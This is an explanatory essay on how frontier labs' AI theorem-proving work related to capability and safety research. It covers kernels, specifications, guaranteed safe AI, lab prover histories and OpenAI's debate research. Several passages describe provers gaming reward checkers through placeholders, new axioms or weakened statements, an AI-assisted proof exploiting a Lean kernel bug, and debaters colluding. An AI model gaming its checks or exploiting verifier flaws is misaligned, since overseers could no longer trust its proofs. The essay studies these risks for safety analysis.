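# Why frontier AI labs ran theorem proving as capability research rather than safety research

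## Machine-checked proofs, and what makes research count as safety or capability

Automated theorem proving is the attempt to make computers find mathematical proofs. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) calls Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from a classic treatise on logic, the first AI program in history. Since 2016, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used machine learning to build AI provers, which search for and write formal proofs in a logical language so precise that a computer can check every step. Some AI safety researchers badly want such systems. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, and counted two early AI provers, OpenAI's GPT-f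 and Meta's HyperTree Proof Search, among the foundations of their plan. Yet safety teams at the labs seldom ran this work. It mostly sat with people working on reasoning, AI for science, or reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good outcomes). The labs may have chosen this arrangement as a strategy, or it may have resulted from their incentives or from accident.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

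People, and now AI systems, write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. The two that matter most for recent work are Rocq and Lean. Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet began Rocq, formerly called Coq, in 1984 at the French research institute INRIA. Leonardo de Moura developed Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express. Most recent AI provers, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, write their proofs in Lean.

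To prove a theorem in Lean, the user states it as a goal and then enters tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction on n". Each tactic replaces a goal with simpler ones, and the user continues until no goals remain. Meanwhile, the tactics build a proof term, one long expression in Lean's core language. Lean treats the theorem's statement as a type, like the labels programmers use to distinguish numbers from lists, and treats a proof as an expression of that type. Lean can therefore check a proof by type checking, the process a compiler uses to reject a program that adds a number to a word.

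The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that performs this check. Tactics can be elaborate, buggy or guessed by a neural network, because a bad tactic at worst produces a term that the kernel rejects. Lean and Rocq both rely on this design. Rocq's developers call it the de Bruijn criterion, which means keeping the code that everyone has to trust small and isolated, however complex the rest becomes.

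Machine-checked proofs appeal to safety researchers because a proof can be very hard to find, but checking it is quick and takes little code. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, another proof language, written in 300 lines of Python. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so people could accept proofs from an AI system whose intentions they don't trust at all.

That argument needs a correct kernel, and in 2026 Lean's turned out to have flaws. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of nested definition, and the team pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal report.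 Lean (2026) acknowledged that while the bug was open, a malicious program could make the kernel accept any theorem. Even the strictest procedure that Lean's developers recommend, which rebuilds a proof in an isolated environment and replays it through one or more kernels, would not have stopped such a program.

In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of "False", the statement from which every other statement follows. Two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime, the supporting code that the kernel runs on. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, working with the company's internal models. The developers' main defence against such bugs is to have several kernels written by different people, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a mistake in one of them. In slides from June, Lean (2026) listed three alternatives to the official kernel.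 The defence is imperfect, since one of September's proofs of "False" also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

Each of these flaws needed a deliberately constructed input, so none of them threatens a mathematician who makes honest mistakes. They matter much more when the proof comes from a system that might be trying to deceive. In their guide to validating proofs, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" category and list "unaligned AI" among the situations that call for the strictest checks.

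### What a specification leaves out

A kernel determines whether a proof establishes its statement, but not whether the statement means what readers think it means. Even the strictest checking procedure starts from a trusted file in which somebody has written the statement. For software, the statement is a specification, a formal account of what the program must do, and software verification means proving that code meets it.

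Sorting is the standard teaching example, and the course chapter *Specifications in Practice* contains a full treatment in Lean. Suppose somebody wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and writes down only the obvious requirement, that the output be in order:

```lean
def InOrder (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def lazySort : List Nat → List Nat := fun _ => []

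theorem lazySort_inOrder : InOrder lazySort := by
  intro xs
  exact List.Pairwise.nil
```

A function `f` satisfies `InOrder` if, for every input list `xs`, each number in the output is at most as large as every number after it. The function `lazySort` ignores its input and returns the empty list. Its proof takes an arbitrary list, then applies the library fact that an empty list has nothing out of order. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because the theorem is true, even though the function is useless.

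The repair is to require also that the output be a rearrangement of the input:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

`lazySort` now fails on the list 3, 1, 2, because the empty list it returns is not a rearrangement of that list. The new condition would not have been enough alone, because a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. A finite list of numbers has exactly one sorted rearrangement, so any two functions that satisfy both conditions in `Sorts` return the same output on every input. Insertion sort puts each number into its place in an already sorted list. Proving that it satisfies `Sorts` takes four short lemmas, and the proof covers lists of every length, which no amount of testing could do.

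A function that tries every rearrangement until it finds a sorted one also meets `Sorts`, because the specification sets no limit on time or memory. Twenty distinct numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so at a billion tries a second the search could take 77 years. The proof is also about the function as Lean's logic defines it, while a computer runs a compiled version on a runtime and hardware that the proof does not cover.

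Both gaps have appeared in working software. In *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, bumbledraven (2026) shared on Hacker News a blog post about a program with a Lean proof of correctness. The proven code itself had no errors, but the blogger still found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification ruled out. The other was a memory error in the C++ runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct.

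The same weakness affects AI provers during training. In reinforcement learning, a system produces thousands of candidate proofs and earns a reward for those that pass the check. But a Lean file can compile without proving the intended theorem. It can contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, assume a convenient new axiom, or restate the theorem in a weaker form. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), who built a checking service at the company Axiom Math, warn that a checker that lets these through would teach the model to game its reward. Their tool compares each candidate with a separate file that holds the intended statement, so the check is only as reliable as that file.

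Writing such statements, and translating whole proofs, used to take specialists years. The mathematician Thomas Hales turned to computer checking after referees could not certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. The translation took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of proof scripts, The Indian Express reports. In autoformalization, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical or technical text into a formal language. Yang and colleagues explain that the field long lacked matched pairs of informal and formal text to train on, until large language models could either generate the pairs or translate without special training. Hales now calls autoformalization "a practical reality in 2026".

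If one system translates a claim into formal language and then proves its own translation, the kernel checks only the proof, so the risk moves to the translation. In October 2026 a preprint argued that the Lean formalization accompanying OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, did not correspond to the argument in the paper. A formal proof can take a different route from the written one and still be valid. A mistranslated statement would be worse, because a valid proof of it would not establish the original claim.

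### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Safety researchers who want proofs about AI systems face the sorting problem on a far larger scale. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how its 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, hope to deal with it. The paper defines an AI system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components.

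The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This guarantee may be a formal proof, a bound on the probability of failure or, where neither is possible, an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation.

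One of their examples is an AI system that translates C code into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. The world model contains only constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. The verifier has to show that the translation meets the specification under those assumptions.

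Dalrymple and colleagues place the AI prover in the verifier. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for humans to read and check). Ordinary testing and automated attacks fall in the lower half, and only levels 8 to 10 give the strong guarantees they want. Reaching those levels takes highly specialised labour even for simple software, which is why progress in AI proving matters to them. They also sketch how to train a prover. Language models would first extract statements from the mathematical and computer science literature and formalize them. A translator and a prover would then improve together by reinforcement learning, with each success used to train both. They argue for this design on safety grounds, because an agent that only exchanges formal statements with a proof checker takes no actions in the world and learns little about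 it, so it has little scope to seek power.

The other two components have to come from elsewhere, and the specification seems the harder one to complete. "Never give harmful advice" has no agreed formal meaning. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and a measurable proxy for harm can stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specifications with AI assistance. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by proposing and criticising specifications, but that work suits a broadly capable model more than a prover.

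The accuracy of the world model limits what a proof can guarantee about the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a proof shows a system stays safe for *n* steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the real system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the proof guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance of safety. A stronger prover does not raise that figure. They reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them.

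How much of a safety guarantee a prover supplies therefore depends on the system. For a sorting function or an encryption routine, the world model is only a few assumptions about inputs and attackers, and experts can often write the specification, so a good prover supplies most of what is missing. For a general-purpose assistant operating in the open world, it supplies perhaps the most tractable third.

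### Four markers of capability and safety research

Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research is meant to prevent them from causing harm or acting against their developers' intentions. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work. Classifying theorem proving by its effects would not help much, because a prover that learns on competition problems may later prove that critical infrastructure is secure.

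Whether theorem proving counts as safety or capability research depends heavily on its purpose. Yang and colleagues, whose first author worked at Meta's research lab FAIR, argue for formal mathematics mainly on capability grounds, because a proof assistant gives automatic feedback where human-written training data is scarce and catches plausible but false reasoning. They present cheaper software verification as an application. A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro had treated the same techniques as the route to controllable AI.

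Outsiders can't easily tell the purposes of a company, which can have several at once. Four things are easier to observe, and together they are a fair substitute for knowing those purposes.

1. Which team ran the work. Work by an alignment or safety team counts towards safety research, and work by a reasoning, reinforcement-learning or science team counts towards capability research. The weakness of this marker is that labs reorganise often and many papers list authors without their teams.
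2. The stated aim, in the paper or announcement. It costs nothing to mention trustworthy software in an introduction, so a stated aim carries more weight if it visibly shaped the design of the system.
3. What the proofs were about. Olympiad problems and library theorems have no direct bearing on harm. Proofs about deployed software do, and so do proofs about the code that runs an AI model.
4. How success was measured. A medal or the share of a benchmark solved is a capability measure; Xin and colleagues, for instance, cite their company's 12 out of 12 on the 2025 Putnam competition. Security flaws removed, or errors that a human supervisor caught with the system's help, would be safety measures.

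The markers can conflict. A science team might prove an encryption library correct, which would look like capability research judged by the team and safety research judged by the subject. In that case, little more than the organisation chart may separate the two kinds of research. The reverse happens in scalable oversight, the study of how weaker judges can supervise AI systems whose work they could not have produced. A safety team may choose school mathematics simply because the answers are easy to check. The resulting proofs or solutions look like capability work, and the benchmark scores may too, although the team and the aim are plainly about safety.

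When the stated aim of research conflicts with its measure of success, the measure is usually better evidence of the research's purpose, because it is what the researchers were trying to raise. This is especially true of reinforcement learning. If a checked proof serves only as a reward, the lab may care little about the theorem, and the product is a more capable model.

Selsam's reports on the Lean kernel are an awkward case for all four. The subject suggests safety, since trusting any proof from an untrusted AI system requires a sound kernel. Reporting a flaw that the developers then fix is also a safety result by most standards. But Lean's release notes name only his employer, OpenAI, and not his team or the company's reasons for the work. The work also used OpenAI's internal models, whose growing ability to find such flaws is itself a capability.

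## The first theorem-proving efforts at Google, OpenAI and Meta, 2016 to 2022

The labs' work on AI provers began with a modest task called premise selection, which means picking out the few known theorems worth using in a proof. Fully automatic provers already existed in 2016, but they worked poorly with large libraries of theorems because every extra fact multiplied the steps they could try. *DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) used neural networks to select the premises. Five of its six authors worked at Google, including Geoffrey Irving and Christian Szegedy, whose careers later took very different directions.

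### Google: choosing facts, then writing proofs

DeepMath worked on the Mizar library, which held 57,917 formalized theorems and lemmas. One network turns the conjecture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a candidate fact. A final network takes both lists and estimates the probability that the fact will help prove the conjecture. The system ranks all earlier facts this way and passes the top 16 to E, a conventional prover with no neural network. If E fails, the system passes it the top 32, and so on up to 1,024.

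On about 2,700 held-out theorems, E proved 67.9 per cent with the best combination of networks and 65.1 per cent with an older method that used hand-designed features. Those theorems came from the 56 per cent of the library that automated methods could already prove, so neither figure is a good measure of performance on hard mathematics. The networks also proved theorems that the older method missed, which is better evidence that they had learned something new. All the methods together proved 80.9 per cent of the held-out theorems, and two of the networks helped to prove 823 theorems that no automated method had proved before.

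Alemi and colleagues gave a practical motive. They wrote that mathematics underlies computer chips, transit systems and financial infrastructure, so "the correctness of many of these systems can be reduced to mathematical proofs". They cited two landmarks of software verification, the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. Of all the lab papers from this period, theirs comes closest to the concerns of guaranteed safe AI, though they wanted to make ordinary infrastructure reliable, not AI. Their experiments used only a mathematical library.

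The same introduction argues that autoformalization and automated proving could help each other, an idea Szegedy would pursue for years. A strong prover can filter out bad translations, and a good translator can give the prover a vast library to learn from.

Later work at Google included *HolStep* (Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy, 2017), which released a dataset of intermediate steps in formal proofs for researchers who wanted to train networks to filter or generate such steps. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) treats *HolStep* and DeepMath as the seminal works on premise selection.

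Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019), in *HOList*, then used a neural network to write whole proofs. They built a benchmark from the 29,462 theorems in HOL Light, the proof assistant used in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. For each goal, their prover, DeepHOL, ranks 41 tactics and the earlier theorems that many of those tactics take as inputs. HOL Light applies the suggestions and returns any subgoals, and the process repeats until no goals remain or the search reaches its limit.

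DeepHOL learned first by imitating human proofs and then by reinforcement learning. In each round of reinforcement learning, it attempted 2,000 randomly chosen training theorems, and each success became new training data. If a tactic had received more theorems than it needed, the system removed the extra ones and kept them as examples of what not to choose. With imitation alone, DeepHOL proved at most 32.7 per cent of 3,225 validation theorems. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 38.9 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent for HOL Light's built-in prover. Bansal and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning could also run without human proofs, but that it then produced worse provers.

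A separate checker replays each DeepHOL proof through HOL Light's kernel, about 400 lines of code, so nobody has to trust DeepHOL or the software that connects it to the proof assistant. Safety researchers later valued this property, but Bansal and colleagues wanted it because a single bug could ruin a long formalization. Their stated long-term goal was the automatic formalization of large theories, and they called formal reasoning "one of the most challenging case studies in AI". They mentioned software verification only in passing, in a list of what people had done with a rival proof assistant.

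### OpenAI: the GPT-f loop

DeepHOL could only choose from fixed lists of tactics and theorems, but many proofs also need an expression that appears in neither list. For example, one way to prove 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, a very simple proof language, is to apply the rule that two things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. The goal doesn't show what the common thing should be. The proof in Metamath's main library uses 4 + 1, which leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is the definition of 5. A search program can't try every expression that might go there, but a language model can guess a good one.

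Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, built OpenAI's first AI prover, GPT-f, on that observation. It works in a loop:

1. The system takes an open goal from a queue, which at the start contains only the theorem itself. A language model with up to 774 million parameters reads the goal as text and writes 32 candidate proof steps.
2. A Metamath kernel checks each candidate. It rejects the invalid ones, and each valid step produces new subgoals, which join the queue.
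3. A value estimate, a number for how likely the system is to prove a goal, determines which goal it tries next.
4. The search ends when some chain of steps leaves nothing to prove, or when the system has used up its budget, 128 goals in most of the experiments.
5. The proofs it has found go into the training data, the researchers retrain the model, and the loop starts again with a better model.

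The value estimate took some work. In the simplest version, the queue favours goals that the model reached through steps it considered likely. Those probabilities multiply along a path, so deep goals score badly and the search spreads out instead of going deep. Polu and Sutskever therefore trained the same model to predict whether a search would succeed in proving a given goal. The labels needed no human work, because each past search showed which goals it had proved and which it had not. A step is useful only if all its subgoals can be proved, so the value of a goal *g* is a product:

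V(g) = ∏ f(g′)

Here f(g′) is the model's estimated probability of proving g′, and the product runs over all subgoals that the same step created. A subgoal with a near-zero probability therefore lowers the scores of the others from that step, and the system stops spending time on them.

GPT-f proved 56.22 per cent of about 1,000 held-out Metamath theorems, compared with 21.16 per cent for the best earlier system. On the validation set, a 700-million-parameter model trained only on formal proofs solved 31.6 per cent of theorems. Pretraining on web text, code and mathematical writing raised that to 42.6 per cent, and two rounds of learning from its own proof searches raised it to 47.2 per cent. Allowing 32 attempts per theorem instead of four added another nine points. Later systems scaled up the learning from searches, but here it contributed less than either pretraining or the extra attempts.

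The Metamath community accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs into its library because they were shorter than the existing ones. Polu and Sutskever believed this was the first time a deep-learning system had contributed to a formal mathematics library.

They gave three reasons for choosing theorem proving. Proofs require general reasoning, so "an advance in theorem proving is also an advance in reasoning more broadly". Proofs can be checked quickly, which makes them a good setting for search methods. A checker also lets the system generate its own training data, which is otherwise hard to collect for reasoning. They compared theorem proving to the game of Go, where self-play had worked well. Neither AI safety nor software verification is among their reasons. In 2024, *Proving Theorems Recursively* still described most search-based neural provers as following their approach.

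### miniF2F, a common test with faulty statements

Google and OpenAI had each tested on a different library, so nobody could compare their results. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) offered a common test of 488 formalized problems, ranging from school and undergraduate exercises to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, with half for validation and half for testing. The paper presented the test as a step towards the IMO Grand Challenge, a 2019 proposal to build an AI system that wins an IMO gold medal with formal proofs. Daniel Selsam, the first-named proposer, reported bugs in the Lean kernel seven years after the proposal.

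With eight attempts per problem, GPT-f solved 1.6 per cent of the benchmark's test problems in Metamath and 29.2 per cent in Lean. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to Lean's tactics. One problem is to prove that *ab* ≤ 1 whenever *a*² + *b*² = 2. The proof uses the fact that (*a* − *b*)² can't be negative, so 2*ab* is at most *a*² + *b*². In Lean, GPT-f called a tactic for nonlinear arithmetic and passed it three facts, including that one, and the tactic did the algebra. In Metamath, the model would have had to write out every rewriting step. The tactic fails without the facts GPT-f supplied, so the proof needed both the network and the conventional software.

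Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-f with GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger general language model, which answered in ordinary prose. GPT-3 had scored 6.0 per cent on algebra and 3.9 per cent on number theory in the wider collection from which they took part of miniF2F. GPT-f in Lean solved 51.4 and 41.7 per cent of the formalized problems in those subjects. The researchers called the comparison approximate, and it favours the formal system because the formal version of a problem that asks for an answer usually states that answer, so the prover only has to confirm it. They conceded that this is sometimes much easier.

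The larger problem, as in the sorting example, was that the kernel checks the proof but not the statement. Zheng and colleagues estimated that a trained person needs about 15 minutes to formalize a problem and half that to review it. On the day OpenAI announced its next prover, Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, pointed out in the Lean community's chat that one of the displayed statements defined the function *f* where it should have defined *g*. Stanislas Polu, who led the work, agreed within half an hour. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, later audited the whole benchmark and found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements in more than half of the problems. When they tested a full pipeline, which translates each problem and then proves it, the best accuracy was about 40 per cent on the original set and 70 per cent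 on their corrected one. The field had relied on this benchmark for four years. If a few hundred school problems are this hard to formalize correctly, specifications for software, let alone for AI behaviour, will need much more checking than they usually get.

### OpenAI in 2022: a curriculum of statements

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave a prover a large collection of statements of varying difficulty, without proofs. The prover solves the easy ones, trains on those proofs, and can then solve slightly harder ones. The collection takes the place of the opponent in self-play. A Go program can always find an opponent of its own strength by playing itself, but theorems don't adjust to a prover's level, and a prover learns nothing from a problem that is far too hard.

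To test the idea, they generated 5,600 inequalities in Lean and controlled how many standard inequalities each one combined. At the deepest level, search without retraining found no proofs, even with repeated attempts, while search with retraining found six. The number is small, but the result shows that the loop solved problems that extra computing time alone had not. By the ninth round, the system had generated more than 90 per cent of its training data.

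For miniF2F, Polu and colleagues formalized 327 textbook and competition problems by hand as a curriculum, and the prover solved 100 of them. With 64 attempts per problem, its test score rose from 33.6 per cent before the loop to 36.6 per cent after it. They acknowledged that the prover could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning and was "still very far from being competitive with the brightest students".

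The public version, OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), highlighted two problems adapted from the IMO. The paper notes that the formal version of one is much weaker than the original.

The paper's introduction names software verification as an important practical problem to which strong results in formal mathematics "could even be applicable". But its main argument is again about games: formal mathematics, like Go, has an automatic way of deciding success, but its scope is far wider, so success there would mean more. Nothing in the training data or the tests involves software, so the stated interest in verification did not shape the design and counts for little as evidence of why the work was done.

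### Meta: HyperTree Proof Search

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, most of them at Meta AI Research, took the search method in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) from AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing chess and Go. A game-playing program can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies, but a theorem prover has to prove every subgoal that a tactic creates, or the attempt fails.

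Their search therefore selects an entire partial proof at a time. Starting from the theorem, it picks the most promising tactic for each goal and follows all the resulting subgoals down to those it has not yet explored. A language model proposes tactics for each of these, and the proof assistant rejects the invalid ones. A part of the model called the critic then estimates how likely each remaining goal is to be provable. Working back up to the theorem, the search scores each attempt at a tactic by multiplying the estimates for its subgoals. If a tactic leaves two subgoals, one already proved and the other with an estimated 10 per cent chance, that attempt scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The search averages each tactic's scores over all attempts and gives the average more weight as the number of attempts grows.

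Meta also trained its system differently. OpenAI had alternated between long rounds of search and retraining. Meta's provers ran continuously, sent proofs to the trainers as they found them, and fetched an updated model every five minutes. Meta's system beat OpenAI's result on the miniF2F test set within about 230 days of processor time on Nvidia's A100 chip, compared with about 2,000 days for OpenAI's.

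| System | Proof assistant | Attempts per problem | miniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of Lean tactics, no neural network (Zheng and colleagues) | Lean | 1 | 18.0% |
| GPT-f (Zheng and colleagues) | Metamath | 8 | 1.6% |
| GPT-f (Zheng and colleagues) | Lean | 8 | 29.2% |
| Statement curriculum (Polu and colleagues) | Lean | 64 | 36.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search (Lample and colleagues) | Lean | 64 | 41.0% |

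The headline percentages were higher than the results on unseen theorems. Lample and colleagues reported that their system proved 82.6 per cent of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, but it had practised on those statements, though without seeing their proofs. On unseen statements it proved 72.4 per cent, still well above GPT-f's 56.2 per cent, although the two groups used different random test sets. Meta AI (2022) announced a 20 per cent improvement on miniF2F and ten solved IMO problems, five times as many as any earlier system. On the unseen half of miniF2F, the gain over OpenAI was 4.4 percentage points, or 12 per cent.

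In its paper, Meta presented theorem proving as a way to help mathematicians. It argued that proofs have become so long that referees miss errors, that few mathematicians use proof assistants because formalization is so laborious, and that a good prover "could significantly reduce the effort required to formalize existing mathematics". Meta gave software verification as a reason only in its public announcement. It explained there that the tools for verifying software and for proving theorems are the same, and that the main difference is whether the model trains on functions or, as Meta's did, on theorems. It named cryptography and aerospace as possible uses.

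### What the proofs were for

Two of the four markers are unambiguous. The proofs were about mathematics in every case, and the researchers measured success by the share of theorems or competition problems their systems solved. Nobody measured bugs removed or errors caught by a supervisor. None of the researchers presented their paper as the work of a safety or alignment team, although author lists are weak evidence of which team did the work. The stated aims vary more. Google's researchers wanted formalized mathematics and, in 2016, reliable infrastructure. Meta's wanted help for mathematicians. OpenAI's wanted better reasoning and were the most explicit that theorem proving was a means to it.

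I'd rather not lean too hard on the missing safety language.

The checker's role in the papers matters more than the absence of such language. Safety researchers value the checker's kernel because it lets people accept work from a system they don't trust, while OpenAI's and Meta's researchers valued it mainly because it grades millions of attempts without human help, much as the rules of Go decide who has won. The same few hundred lines of code serve both purposes, and a lab that wants only the grading doesn't need to involve its safety team.

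Some people outside the labs took it for granted at the time that this was capability research, but disagreed over whether it was a comparatively safe kind. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *openai solves some formal math olympiad problems*, one commenter asked OpenAI's staff to stop. Another found it strange that this work attracted such criticism, since among capability research it was "some of the best from an alignment perspective". That commenter pointed to proposals for AI systems that master science and mathematics but know little about people, and so are less able to manipulate them. The thread also contains the hope that such systems might produce the mathematics needed to solve alignment before they become general. The objection there rests on the correspondence between proofs and programs, which also lets Lean check a proof by type checking. If proving a theorem and writing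 a program are formally the same activity, a system that is good at proofs may not be far from one that can write AI software.

Irving's later career shows how loosely theorem proving and AI safety were connected. In 2017 he co-wrote another paper with Szegedy, on neural networks that guide the search inside the E prover, and moved to OpenAI. There he turned to AI safety and was first author of *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposes that a human judge an argument between two AI systems. Both lines of work concern how to check what a powerful system produces, but debate relies on a person for the final check instead of a proof kernel.

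Szegedy continued to work on formal mathematics, and in 2020 he argued that autoformalization was a promising path to general AI. This extended the DeepMath paper's idea that translation and proving could help each other. He co-wrote *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), which took its competition problems from miniF2F, and in 2023 he co-founded Elon Musk's company xAI. His work belongs with capability research because he saw verification as a way to make AI systems more capable, though it would also supply what advocates of guaranteed safe AI need.

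The groups at OpenAI and Meta lost their leading members soon after 2022. Polu left OpenAI and co-founded Dust, which makes AI assistants for businesses. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of the Meta group co-founded the AI company Mistral in 2023. OpenAI's next famous result in olympiad mathematics came in 2025, when a team of Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown reached gold-medal level on the IMO problems using general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal verification tools, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

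Months earlier, Yang and colleagues had asked how far such informal training could go, pointing out that many answers in advanced mathematics are not numbers that a program can compare with an answer key. The 2025 result did not settle the question for research mathematics, but it showed that olympiad problems no longer required a formal grader. Labs that had taken up proof assistants mainly to train reasoning therefore lost much of their original reason to use them.

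## OpenAI's safety research on checking mathematical reasoning, 2018 to 2024

OpenAI also studied how to check mathematical reasoning written in ordinary language, which no kernel can check. This work began in 2018, two years before GPT-f, and continued until 2024. The researchers presented it wholly or partly as AI safety research. Much of the mathematics was easier than GPT-f's, and some of it was grade-school word problems, because the researchers mainly wanted to know how a judge could tell good reasoning from bad.

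### Debate before a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to help people judge an AI system's answers. People can train an AI system by demonstrating a task or, if they can't do the task themselves, by judging the results. Few people can do a backflip, for example, but most can tell whether a robot has done one. Some answers, however, are too complicated for people to judge alone because they contain flaws that a person would miss without help.

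In a debate, two AI systems each commit to an answer to the same question. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The systems could train by self-play, as AlphaZero did for Go. The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues left to be tested by experiment.

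They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, where "fast" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only easy questions. If a stronger system may supply a candidate answer *x* for H to check, H can also settle questions that are hard to solve but easy to check, the class called NP. A debate adds an opponent who replies with an objection *y*, and the first debater wins if

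∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

In words, the question *q* has an answer that survives every objection. Each further exchange adds another pair of quantifiers. If the number of exchanges may grow with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to about a billion. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it in the same way, and this repeats until a single number is left after 30 rounds. The judge tests whether that number is prime. The judge has done some additions and one primality test, whereas counting the primes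 without help could have meant testing a billion numbers. If Alice tells the truth throughout, Bob cannot win.

Computer scientists had studied similar arrangements since the 1980s as interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much stronger prover that it doesn't trust. Interactive proofs can also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, but the verifier has to ask random questions so that a false claim will probably fail, while in a debate the opponent looks for the flaw in a claim.

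The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras studied games in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the advantage even with limited computing time.

The 2018 experiment was much more modest, and its judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. The games involved no human judges and no language, so we can learn little from the result about whether people could judge a real argument.

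Irving and colleagues considered mathematics in a thought experiment about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to a single inference, such as whether a certain functor is unique, given that two facts about uniqueness hold. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still follow the logic. Because Alice said where the *first* mistake was, she can't move on to another step when her objection fails.

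The debate ends at a small logical step like those a kernel checks. Unlike a kernel, the judge checks only the disputed step and can work with an ordinary written proof. But the judge depends on Alice to find the flaw. If a dishonest prover makes an argument convoluted enough, Alice may be confident that it has a flaw and still be unable to say where. Irving and colleagues expected the procedure to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking logical statements full of words they don't understand.

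They also wrote that the judge could fail because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and because sophisticated reasoning often relies on concepts that nobody can formalize. Under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", they wrote that attempts to remove the danger, such as rewarding both debaters for honesty, would let them collude. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's post announcing the paper, Amodei and Irving added that debaters need more computation than systems trained to answer directly, so less safe methods that need less computation might outcompete debate.

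All of this work came from OpenAI's safety team. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described debate as one of the team's techniques for supervising systems stronger than people. By early 2021, Irving had left OpenAI for DeepMind, Dario Amodei had left to co-found Anthropic, and Paul Christiano had left to start a non-profit alignment research group.

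### Rewarding each step of a solution

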